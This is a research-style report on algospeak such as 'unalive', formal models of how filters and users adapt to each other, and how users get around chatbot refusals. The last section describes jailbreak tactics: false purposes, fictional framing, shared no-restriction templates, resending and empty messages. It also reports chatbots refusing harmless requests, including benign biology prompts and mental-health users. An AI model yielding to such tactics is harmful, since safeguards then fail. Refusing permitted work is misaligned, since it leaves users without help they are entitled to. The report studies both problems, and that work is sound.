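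In 2024, visitors to the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle photographed a placard that said the singer Kurt Cobain "un-alived himself at 27". Andrew's CNN report, *The death of Nirvana's frontman is raw for many*, describes a second sign, which said the guest curator had chosen the word out of respect for people who died because of mental health struggles. Many people online found the word disrespectful. A later visitor posted a photograph of what seemed to be a new placard that read "died by suicide". The museum did not answer CNN's questions.

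The word has also lost much of its connection with suicide. Merriam-Webster's entry for *unalive* quotes a 2024 *Newsweek* story about dogs that had not "unalived" a skunk after all, and a 2025 post in which a grandmother "almost unalived" someone who forgot to buy bread. In *We are going to kill "unalive"* (October 2026), Dash called for people to abandon the word and reported hearing "he unalived himself" in conversation about a suicide.

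These examples show that people say and write "unalive" where no filter could affect them, but not how many people do. Teachers and journalists report the word because it surprises them, and they have no reason to report a pupil who says "killed".

### Why did it spread?

The linguist Adam Aleksic, who makes videos as the Etymology Nerd, has given the best-known account. His book *Algospeak* (2025) opens with the Seattle placard. In an interview for The 21st Show's *From cool to selfie to slay*, he traced the word from the 2013 cartoon through a 2018 Roblox meme to TikTok users who wanted to discuss mental health. He said they needed it because "you can't really say 'kill' on TikTok" without the platform suppressing the video. The word then spread offline. *Are we cooked?* (Zomorodi, Cloutier and Meshkinpour, 2026) reports his broader argument that what people see on platforms is changing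 their language both online and off.

The timing supports him. The joke had existed since 2013, but the word took off only after people began using it to avoid TikTok's filter. But TikTok's audience also grew rapidly in early 2020, just as the pandemic made death a common subject. Both could have helped the word spread, alongside the change in moderation.

Aleksic's claim about suppression also goes further than the public evidence supports, but his account requires only that people believed in the penalty. Dash similarly notes that people may be avoiding a penalty they have never tested.

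Other explanations put less weight on the filter. In *Chewed up and spat out* (Hirst, 2026), Andreea Calude, a linguist at the University of Waikato, says that competition for attention online pushes people to produce new words. This could explain why creators invent words at all, including ones like "delulu" (for "delusional") that don't evade a filter. It explains less well why they disguise words about some subjects more than others. In Zhao's Chinese captions, for example, creators most often disguised words about killing, drugs and weapons.

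Humour also helped "unalive" spread, because a joke gives people a reason to repeat a word even if they have never worried about a filter. Deadpool's line makes fun of the kind of censorship that TikTok users later worried about, and Grammarphobia quotes an Instagram joke from 2022 that rewrites Hamlet's question as "to unalive or not to unalive".

Politeness probably best explains why "unalive" survived offline. Aleksic told CNN that pupils now use the word because it makes death easier to talk about, rather than to avoid a ban. Teachers had told him about essays in which Hamlet unalives himself, and some guidance counsellors said their students preferred it to other words for death. He compares it with older euphemisms such as "passed away".

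Nicole Holliday, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that TikTok's moderation mattered, but she points to a growing sensitivity about suicide among younger people as well. She adds that TikTok makes the word "suicide" seem more powerful by censoring it. If she is right, it is hard to tell whether people use a euphemism to get past the filter or to be polite, because the filter helps make the word uncomfortable to use.

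People also disagree about whether any of this is bad. Holliday and Aleksic declined to judge the museum's choice of words, and Holliday described the outrage as the latest in a long series of complaints that young people are too sensitive. Dash thinks that platform owners are choosing a generation's words, and that people who learn to avoid a word may find it harder to think about the subject. The spread of "unalive" is weak evidence that avoiding a word has this effect, since people adopted it to keep talking about suicide.

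These explanations can all be true of different people at different times. A creator might have used "unalive" in 2021 for fear of the filter, a viewer might have copied it because it was funny, and the viewer's younger sister might now use it because "suicide" sounds harsh. To estimate how much the filter contributed, researchers could compare the use of "unalive" on platforms with different rules, as Stewart and colleagues did with eating-disorder tags. They would have to account for people who carry the habit between platforms.

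### Which words outlast the filter?

A coded term is more likely to survive if it is useful for something besides getting past a filter. Holliday told CNN that linguists judge a new word's chances partly by whether it has a use that its synonyms lack. "Unalive" has one, because it is softer than "kill" and less solemn than "passed away". A respelling such as #anarexyia means the same as the original and is harder to type. On Twitter, where nobody had blocked the original tags, only 23 of the 4,043 tweets contained a variant more than one change away from the original. Elaborate respellings seem to last only where a filter blocks the original.

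It is harder to say whether the variants disappear once a platform removes a filter. The best test would be to count them before and after a platform lifts a ban, but Chancellor, Stewart and their colleagues had data only on a ban that stayed in place.

Some substitutes last because they show whose side a person is on. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the watermelon, which became a Palestinian protest symbol after 1967, when Israel banned the display of the Palestinian flag. Israel lifted the ban in 1993, but people still use the watermelon, now mostly as an emoji. The original reason partly remains, since Israeli authorities have continued to treat the flag as possible incitement and some users want to avoid hostile searches. But many people who could post the flag choose the watermelon for its history. "Alphabet mafia", a substitute for "LGBTQIA+", has also become a group marker.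 Some people think outsiders coined it as an insult, but many LGBTQ people now use it for themselves.

Publicity affects secret codes and euphemisms differently. When some Americans began to write "camping" for travelling to another state for an abortion, news coverage soon explained the code publicly, including to anyone who might want to report them, which made it useless as a secret code. A euphemism such as "unalive" becomes more useful as more people understand it, so publicity probably helped it.

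A coded term is a poor target for a filter once it has become ordinary language. Suppose a deployer adds "unalive" to its word list when 1,000 posts a day contain it, 50 of them harmful. Two years later, jokes and film reviews have raised the total to 5,000 posts a day, and harmful ones have doubled to 100. The list still flags every harmful post containing the word, but its precision has fallen from 5% to 2%, and it now flags 4,900 harmless posts a day instead of 950.

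Dash points out that when everyone disguises the words, the filters people choose for themselves to hide upsetting subjects also stop working. Someone who has lost a relative and sets an app to hide posts containing "suicide" will still see posts that say "unalive".

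## What do formal models say about filters and people who adapt to them?

Researchers have treated filter evasion as a mathematical game since at least 2004. In the early models, only spammers disguise anything. Later models, which let anyone do so, show how a stricter filter can burden harmless people and why repeated retraining may never reach a stable point. But researchers developed these later models mostly for spam, loans and school admissions, and some of the models' assumptions fit language badly.

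### A spam filter against a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a contest between a spam filter and a spammer who knows exactly how it works. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary email, and flags an email if its weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer finds the cheapest changes that would bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if getting the email through is worth more than they cost.

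The researchers tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. In one test, the spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each email. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before the tampering and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates how likely it is that an innocent-looking email is altered spam. It missed only 93 spam emails and flagged no legitimate ones, whereas the ordinary filter had flagged two.

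The drop in false positives depends on the assumption that innocent senders never alter their messages. A spammer would rarely send spam unaltered, so an unaltered email that looks like spam is probably innocent. If a support group also disguises its words, a disguise is much poorer evidence of harm, and a filter that assumes only spammers disguise their words will tend to flag the support group.

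Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter respond to each other repeatedly. When the spammer could add words, the two never settled on stable strategies. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped those words, they began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. As a result, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

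### When anyone can pay to look different

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) drops the assumption that only malicious people adapt. It describes a game in which one player, the Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, the Contestant, is anyone being classified, and can spend money or effort to change how they appear. Contestants do this only if acceptance is worth more to them than what they spend. For example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can buy books that no one reads.

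Many earlier models were zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues point out that these models fit college admissions poorly, because a college and a good student both benefit when the college admits the student. They also fit benign evasion poorly, because the deployer and the harmless user both want the post to stay up.

The Jury tries to judge people as they were before they changed. It moves first, so it can allow for their response, usually by being stricter. Finding the best classifier is easy with a single score and a simple cost of change, but it can be computationally infeasible when the costs are complicated. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve is hard in the worst case.

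Suppose a filter removes every post that scores 0.7 or more. Keeping a post up is worth 1 to its writer, and each 0.1 cut from its score takes effort equal to 1 on the same scale. Someone whose post scores 0.74 will disguise it, because getting it just under the threshold takes only about 0.4. Nobody will spend more than 1, so everyone from 0.7 to 0.8 disguises their posts, and the filter removes only posts that originally scored above 0.8.

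The deployer can respond by lowering the threshold to 0.6. Disguising a post that scores above 0.7 would take more than 1 unit of effort, so writers don't bother and the filter catches those posts. The deployer now removes exactly the posts it first intended to remove. But people whose posts score from 0.6 to 0.7 have to disguise their words to stay up, even though the deployer never meant to stop them.

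### Who bears the cost of a stricter threshold?

The score is only an estimate of harm, so some posts above 0.7 are harmless too. Suppose 70 of the 100 posts scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 are harmless, as are 40 of the 100 scoring between 0.7 and 0.8. The scores are evenly spread within each group, and the table leaves out all other posts.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed | 0 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
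| Harmless posts removed | 0 of 110 | 40 of 110 |
| Harmless posts disguised | 40 | 70 |
| Correct decisions | 110 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Social burden per harmless post | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The last row shows social burden, a measure from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). It is the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to incur to get it, whether or not they actually do. At a threshold of 0.7, acceptance would cost 40 harmless writers an average of 0.5 and the other 70 nothing, for a total of 20, or 0.18 per writer. At 0.6, it would cost the 70 an average of 0.5 and the 40 an average of 1.5, for a total of 95, or 0.86 per writer.

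Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. Compared with the threshold that would be best if nobody adapted, any threshold that gives the institution better results also increases the social burden. Among the thresholds worth considering, the one that is best for the institution imposes the highest burden. They argue that institutions should usually choose a threshold between these two, which in the example means between 0.6 and 0.7.

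The burden can also fall unequally, and a stricter filter widens the gap. One reason is that deserving members of some groups get worse scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Another reason is that changing how they appear to the filter may take some people more effort. If it takes one group twice as much effort, that group's burden is twice as large even when the scores are identical.

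Both could apply to a content filter. Someone who writes about surviving a sexual assault uses words that raise the filter's score for a harmless post. A newcomer who doesn't know the current substitutes has to work harder to find one, and readers may not understand the post.

### Filters that change their own data

Deployers keep retraining their filters on recent posts, which people wrote with the previous filter in mind. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this kind of feedback, with strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route, which becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

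In ordinary training, a developer looks for the filter that makes the smallest average error on a fixed set of posts. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed set with *D*(θ), the distribution of posts and correct labels that would arrive if the deployer used a filter with the settings θ. The performative risk is the filter's average error on the posts that arrive in response to it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

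*Z* is a post together with its correct label, E is the average, and the loss ℓ grows as the filter's judgement of the post gets worse. The settings appear twice because they affect both how the filter judges posts and which posts it receives.

A filter is performatively optimal if no other filter has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best filter for the posts that arrive while it is in use, so that retraining on those posts would produce the same filter. A stable filter is not necessarily optimal.

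In the threshold example, suppose the threshold starts at 0.7, moderators correctly label the posts that arrive, and the deployer lowers the threshold slightly whenever that would remove more harmful posts than harmless ones. At first, 60% of the disguised posts clustered just below the threshold are harmful, so the deployer lowers it. As the threshold falls, a larger share of the cluster comes from the mostly harmless group. At about 0.67, only half of the cluster is harmful, and the deployer stops.

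That threshold is stable, but it gives only about 117 correct decisions out of 200, compared with 130 at 0.6. The deployer can't see this from the labels. To find the better threshold, they would have to predict that some writers of harmful posts would stop disguising them if doing so took too much effort.

### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

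ε < γ / β

where ε is the sensitivity of the data, γ is the strong convexity of the loss and β is its smoothness.

Sensitivity, written ε, is how much the incoming posts can change when the deployer changes the filter slightly. Perdomo and colleagues measure this change by the earth mover's distance, which is the work it would take to reshape the old distribution of posts into the new one if both were piles of earth. ε is small if few people react to a new filter or if they react only a little.

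Strong convexity, measured by γ, describes how sharply the loss rises as the filter's settings move away from the best ones. If γ is large, one filter is clearly the best, and a small change in the posts can't move it far. If γ is close to zero, many different filters do almost equally well, so retraining with a few new posts could produce a very different one.

The smoothness constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as a post or the filter's settings change, so a smoother loss has a smaller β. Training follows that slope, so when β is large, a slight change in the posts can change the filter's settings a lot.

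Each round of retraining multiplies the filter's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance, and at most 1/32 of it remains after five rounds. If the ratio is 1 or more, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Retraining might still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does.

One of their examples has no stable point, and retraining alternates forever between two answers. A filter could do the same with a coded term. Suppose the deployer blocks "unalive" after a month in which most posts with the word were harmful. The people writing those posts switch to another term, so the posts that still say "unalive" are nearly all harmless, and retraining unblocks the word. The people writing harmful posts then start using it again. The word would keep going on and off the blocked list, because each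 decision would suit the past month's posts but become wrong once people reacted to it.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using records of 18,357 people and letting applicants alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. When the lender repeatedly retrained its model, the model settled within a few rounds if applicants reacted weakly to it, but not if they reacted strongly. When the lender instead adjusted its model only slightly each round, the model still settled at the weaker reaction strengths tested, although even the weakest was too strong for the theory to guarantee this.

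Filters built on neural networks generally don't meet this condition, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) eases this problem by stating the conditions in terms of a model's predictions. Under those conditions, retraining gets close to a stable classifier but does not always reach one exactly.

Keeping old data also helps. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. In the "unalive" example, a deployer that kept several months of posts would have both harmful and harmless uses in its training data, and might stop switching between extremes.

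Language also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, divide the incoming data into a part that responds to the model and a part that changes independently. If the independent part always makes up at least a share α of the data, the condition loosens to

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β)

If half of all posts come from people who ignore the filter, retraining can tolerate twice as much sensitivity among the rest. But the stable filter can shift when a new joke or film changes what people mean by a word. The more it shifts, the larger the error that Lee and Zrnic's bound allows, so their result supports retraining mainly when language changes slowly.

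### People who copy, guess and get it wrong

In the basic strategic model, everyone knows the filter and calculates the best response to it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that the model's predictions are unrealistic. In the threshold example, a filter set at 0.6 would receive no posts scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, and a dense cluster just below 0.6. American credit scores show no such gap around 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Scores in New York's high school exams did cluster at the pass mark, but only while teachers could adjust them during grading. Those teachers knew the rule and controlled the score, whereas a TikTok creator is more like a pupil, who can only influence it.

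Stable points can also disappear if even a few people don't adapt. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and some writers never disguise anything. The filter removes their posts that score between 0.65 and 0.7, but moderators label most of these harmless, so the deployer raises the threshold to 0.7. The disguised posts just below 0.7 are mostly harmful, so the deployer lowers it again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with random errors that average to zero. This removes the artificial gap and restores stable points. The institution's best threshold also becomes less strict, which lowers the social burden.

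People do seem to make such mistakes. In a user study for *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), most participants responded less than optimally even after the researchers explained how much each feature mattered. But errors about content filters probably don't average out. A rumour that TikTok punishes the word "sex" leads people who believe it to disguise the word, and nobody spreads the opposite rumour.

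Keeping the filter secret doesn't necessarily help the deployer. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. Someone who has no way of passing would stay as they are if the rule were public, and the decision-maker would see their true features. When the rule is secret, the same person may change anyway, and the decision-maker learns from misleading data.

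In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the weight people keep giving to older classifiers. If *m* is 0.9, there can be up to about ten times as many mistakes. In other cases, the extra factor is the number of different originals that people could disguise as the same text. These limits are for the hardest possible sequences of people, so they don't predict how a real platform would fare. Shao and colleagues also assume that people's beliefs come from filters that once existed, so their model leaves out unfounded rumours.

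*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes a model by Hikri and Rosenfeld in which uncertainty has the opposite effect. The deployer announces a set of possible classifiers, and people disguise themselves only if they could pass every one of them. The larger the set, the fewer people can do this. But Klug and Yurechko's TikTok creators disguised more words to be safe when they were unsure of the rules. Disguising a word takes them little effort, and they may be content to improve their chances without being certain of passing.

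Many people copy a spelling they have seen elsewhere without considering the filter. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, model a version of this in which people change their features to resemble those of similar people whom the classifier has visibly accepted. They prove that the standard model can't represent this behaviour, because each person's choice depends on other people's features as well as on the classifier.

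On social media, the accepted examples are the posts that stay up, so people who imitate them could keep using a disguise long after the platform stops penalising the original word. Lv and colleagues test their method on synthetic data and standard decision problems, not on posts. The imitators in their model still want a favourable decision, unlike people who copy a word as a joke.

### When a disguise becomes cheaper or changes the message

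The basic models keep the cost of a disguise fixed, but the cost of using a coded term falls as more readers learn it. In the threshold example, suppose a popular new term halves the cost from 10 to 5 per point of score. Writers would then be willing to lower a score by up to 0.2 instead of 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, everyone up to 0.8 could hide again, and the deployer would have to lower the threshold to 0.5 to catch posts above 0.7. That would also put pressure on harmless people with scores from 0.5 to 0.6.

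A shared vocabulary also conflicts with the assumption in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem that a filter brings in the same distribution of posts whenever it is used. If TikTok went back to its filter from before "unalive" existed, people wouldn't forget the word. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) partly solves this problem by letting people's response depend on the current state of the population as well as the classifier. The paper applies this model to groups that learn about a new classifier at different speeds, and gives conditions under which retraining still settles.

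*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) lets one person's change affect other people. A coded term would have such an effect if each use made it easier for others to understand. This would help harmful and harmless writers alike, so the deployer couldn't assume that a disguise that takes less effort mainly benefits the people it wants to protect.

In the basic models, a disguised post is also worth as much to its writer as the original, which leaves out the trade-off between readability and detection that Fillies and colleagues describe. If half the audience can't follow a disguised post, keeping it up may be worth only 0.5 in the threshold example, and its writer won't be willing to lower its score as far.

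A harder problem is that adapting to a filter can change what words mean. Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy by the correct label of the original input, and Perdomo and colleagues' lending simulation assumes that changing a feature doesn't change whether someone repays. The assumption that the correct outcome stays fixed holds for "seggs", which means the same as "sex", but fails for "grape", because using it to disguise "rape" changed the correct label for some threats. The more general theory of performative prediction allows labels to change with the filter.

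*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies strategic classification to moderation. In its model, users alter their posts to follow a harmful trend, and a filter can limit how much they alter them. The deployer balances that benefit against free speech, which suffers when the filter would block the version of a post its writer most wants to publish.

These models treat it as a benefit when someone edits a post that would fail the filter until it passes. That makes sense if the writer removes an insult. But a sex educator who changes "sex" to "seggs" hasn't changed her message, and the edit is only a burden to her. Both posts pass, so a deployer that measures compliance by what passes can't distinguish a changed message from a disguised one.

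### Would it help to check for disguises?

A deployer could also leave the threshold alone and try to catch people who disguise their posts. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study this kind of policy in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, using examples such as a lender that checks applicants' claims. Their model accounts for audits that wrongly accuse honest people.

In one model's main example, a loan applicant can either earn a credential to qualify, which costs 0.6, or exaggerate their assets, which costs 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender catches 5% of false claims, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

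At a detection rate of 20%, the applicant would already lose 0.6 by lying, as much as by being honest. Auditing more than that doesn't change this applicant's behaviour, but leads to more false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that total welfare is highest when the institution audits just enough to deter gaming.

Frequent checks with mild penalties can deter people as much as rare checks with harsh ones. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and harsh penalties, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare would prefer the opposite. A deployer using harsh penalties might ban a few accounts for using coded terms, so a harmless person flagged by mistake would lose their whole account. A deployer using mild penalties might instead remove individual posts more often.

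Lending differs from content filtering in what honest people can do instead of gaming the system. A loan applicant can earn a credential, but someone whose harmless post is wrongly flagged cannot make it more harmless. If the deployer deters disguise without correcting the false positive, that person can only accept the removal or avoid the subject.

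## How do ordinary users get around chatbot refusals, and how fast do their prompts change?

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user can reword it and see within seconds whether the new wording works, much as Roblox players can. A failed attempt usually takes only a little time. A TikTok creator who disguises a caption, by contrast, may never learn whether the disguise mattered.

Algospeak relies on human readers, but a private chat has none besides the user. The model that has to understand the request often also decides whether to refuse it, and if a respelling hid the request from the model completely, the model couldn't answer it. Changing the context, such as the reason for asking, therefore makes more sense than disguising individual words.

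Privacy also affects how workarounds spread. People picked up "unalive" by seeing it in posts and comments, but they can't see the wording that worked in someone else's chat unless that person publishes it. Chatbot workarounds therefore have to spread through forums and websites.

### Ways around a refusal

The simplest way to get around a refusal is to rephrase the request. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT why it was qualified to be a community assistant. ChatGPT replied that a language model had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question, and received an outline and a sample answer. The refusal was about ChatGPT's lack of qualifications rather than safety, so the student wasn't evading a filter. But rephrasing can also help when a filter has misread a harmless request.

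A user can also state a purpose. Someone who asks which common medicines are dangerous to combine might add that they look after an elderly parent. This gives the chatbot context it lacked if it is true, but the chatbot usually can't check. Fictional framing makes the request part of a story. A crime novelist has an honest reason to do this, but anyone can claim to be writing a crime novel.

Shared templates take less thought, because the user only has to paste in a prompt that someone else has written and fill the gap left for their own question. The prompt often tells the chatbot to play a character without restrictions.

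People were already using these methods in ChatGPT's first weeks. *Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2025) analysed 372 randomly chosen posts from ChatGPT's Reddit forum, dated up to 9 January 2023. It classed 201 as playful, and 27 of those involved tricking ChatGPT, mostly to get past its restrictions. Fourteen users told it to drop the restrictions, many using a shared template. Ten changed the apparent purpose of the request, and only three altered its language or encoding. Some wanted dangerous instructions, but one trick only revealed the current date, which ChatGPT normally claimed not to know. People tend to post tricks that are funny or surprising, so these counts don't show how often users tried each method in private.

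Some users get an answer by sending the same prompt again or taking it to another chatbot with different rules. Resending can work because chatbots generate text partly at random, so they may answer a prompt they refused before. This report doesn't count either method as benign evasion, because the wording stays the same, but both change what a filter receives. If users resend a request, the deployer's data will contain extra copies of it, and if they switch chatbots, that data won't include their later requests.

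### How many people try?

The best figures come from the UK, where Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. The sample was close to representative in age, gender and ethnicity. They then surveyed those who used chatbots at least once a week, and kept 906 after removing people who had failed an attention check or rushed.

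Survey respondents were first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer them or do a task. Those who remembered a refusal were then asked whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused at first, and 231 said they had. The percentage depends on which group they are counted against.

| Group | People | Share who had tried to get around a refusal |
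|---|---|---|
| All weekly users in the final sample | 906 | 25.5% |
| Those who answered whether a chatbot had refused them | 834 | 27.7% |
| Those who answered whether they had tried to get around a refusal | 338 | 68.3% |

The first two rows show how common the behaviour was among regular users. The last row covers people who had met a refusal, more than two thirds of whom had tried at least once to get the answer anyway. Of these 231 people, 114 answered "once" and 117 answered "frequently". The questionnaire offered nothing in between, so somebody who had tried twice had no accurate answer to choose.

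Of the 231 people who tried to get around refusals, 129 wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted particular information, with 103 giving more than one reason. Men were overrepresented, at 168 of the 231, but neither gender nor any other characteristic the researchers tested reliably predicted who would try.

None of this shows that the requests were harmless, because the survey didn't ask what they were. A person who wants "desired information" might be checking the side effects of a medicine or planning to poison someone. Evasion out of curiosity isn't necessarily benign either, because a deployer would still want to refuse someone who asks for bomb-making instructions only to see whether the chatbot will give them.

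Two people gave written reasons that suggest over-refusal. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what people reported, and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead.

The survey answers also depend on respondents' memory and honesty. The question covers everything from repeating a request to pasting in an elaborate template, and the answers don't show whether the attempts worked. The survey is more than two years old, and chatbots and their refusals have changed since.

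### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs don't rely on memory. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used them to estimate whether a refusal makes people leave. Because chatbots' replies are partly random, Kireyev could compare users who had sent nearly identical prompts but received different responses. Simply comparing refused requests with answered ones could mislead, since people who send risky prompts may be more likely to leave whatever the reply. For example, two conversations with the chatbot Vicuna-13b began with the same request for a violent gangster's speech. The user left after Vicuna refused in one conversation and carried on after it complied in the other.

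The logs came from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M records conversations on a site where people try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat records conversations with OpenAI's models, which people could use for free in return for sharing their chats. Kireyev analysed each model separately in each set of logs, which gave 13 groups with enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

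Users were unusually persistent in one group of conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Kireyev had drawn these conversations from prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. After a refusal, 78% of the users' non-empty messages repeated the request or went further. About 17% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 5% after the model had complied. Users also sent empty messages, which made up 41% of all messages after a refusal. An empty message made the model generate another reply, which often contained what it had just refused to write.

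Much of this came from the same people trying repeatedly, so it doesn't describe a typical user. Both collections also attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev studied only prompts with some sign of risk, many of which may have deserved a refusal. The logs also can't show whether people who left gave up, opened a new chat or asked another chatbot.

Interviews give a better idea of why people leave. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support. The study surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had received a refusal while seeking support.

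Several interviewees thought the chatbot had misunderstood them. One mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another was thinking about ways to use a prayer when ChatGPT said it couldn't break curses. Users described feeling angry, ashamed or betrayed, particularly when they had come to think of the chatbot as a friend. After refusals from ChatGPT, one user switched to Google's Gemini, which offered some guidance but was less helpful than the user wanted. Another later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help.

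One user preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject because the refusal made clear that something she had written had triggered the system. People can reword a request only if they realise that the chatbot has refused it, so a soft refusal may lead to fewer attempts to get around the filter without leaving users any more satisfied.

The professionals saw more value in refusals. When participants rated the psychological effect of example refusals on a seven-point scale, where higher was more helpful, professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64. Most of the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences, and the participants were volunteers, so the study can't show how often refusals hurt people. Nor does it show how often they reword their requests. It does show that a harmless user may react to a refusal in ways that leave no disguised text for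 a filter to find. (Interviewees also wanted chatbots to ask what they meant before refusing.)

### How often do chatbots refuse?

Refusals are rare in logs of everyday chatbot use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that they made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. The researchers used a computer to group similar responses in samples of 1,000, then looked for groups of refusals. Both collections consist largely of conversations with models that are now old.

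The figure can be far higher for selected conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one refusal in 138 of 450 WildChat conversations (30.7%). But the study had selected conversations in which people seemed to misunderstand what the chatbot could do, and most of the refusals were about things it couldn't do rather than things it wasn't allowed to do. The study also counted conversations, which can contain many responses, rather than individual responses. Kireyev found that the chatbot Llama-2-13b refused 68% of prompts with some sign of risk, but such prompts are far from ordinary use.

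These percentages don't separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so they don't measure over-refusal. Researchers usually measure it by giving chatbots prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In August 2026, Jordan gave 5,914 such prompts to six models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). On most of the established tests, the models answered nearly everything, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

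The models still refuse some prompts inconsistently. Jordan also gave them 1,149 prompts on controversial subjects, then resent every prompt from either set that a model had refused, four times each. GPT-5.6 sol sometimes refused and sometimes answered nine of these prompts, compared with 30 for Opus 5 and 105 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For these prompts, a user could get past a refusal just by asking again.

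That is less likely to help if a separate filter blocks the request before the model can reply. Jordan recorded these blocks separately from the models' own refusals because nothing a user says earlier in the conversation can change them. Such a filter brings back the division that algospeak depends on, between the program that checks the text and the one that has to interpret it.

Over-refusal is much worse in some specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, refused prompts that the benchmark classed as benign 91.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Each percentage rests on only 12 prompts, tried five times each, so it is weak evidence about biology questions in general. DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused almost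 nothing at any level of risk, so they rarely blocked harmless users but also answered nearly all of the riskier prompts.

The benchmark also tested four other framings. None brought Opus 4.7's refusal rate on the benign prompts below 83.3%, and one raised Nova Pro's overall refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

Refusal rates can differ widely between users even when the average is only 1% or 2%. Someone who asks for recipes and holiday plans may go months without a refusal, while a biologist may get refusals every day and have much more reason to learn workarounds.

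### How fast do jailbreaks change?

A deployer can add a filter that checks prompts for jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot. If people keep changing their jailbreaks, a filter trained on last year's may miss this year's. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

The benign prompts are real ones from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked and labelled these by hand. The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on whether they worked. These are partly simulated because the site recorded votes but not how often people used each template, so the researchers had to estimate this from archived copies.

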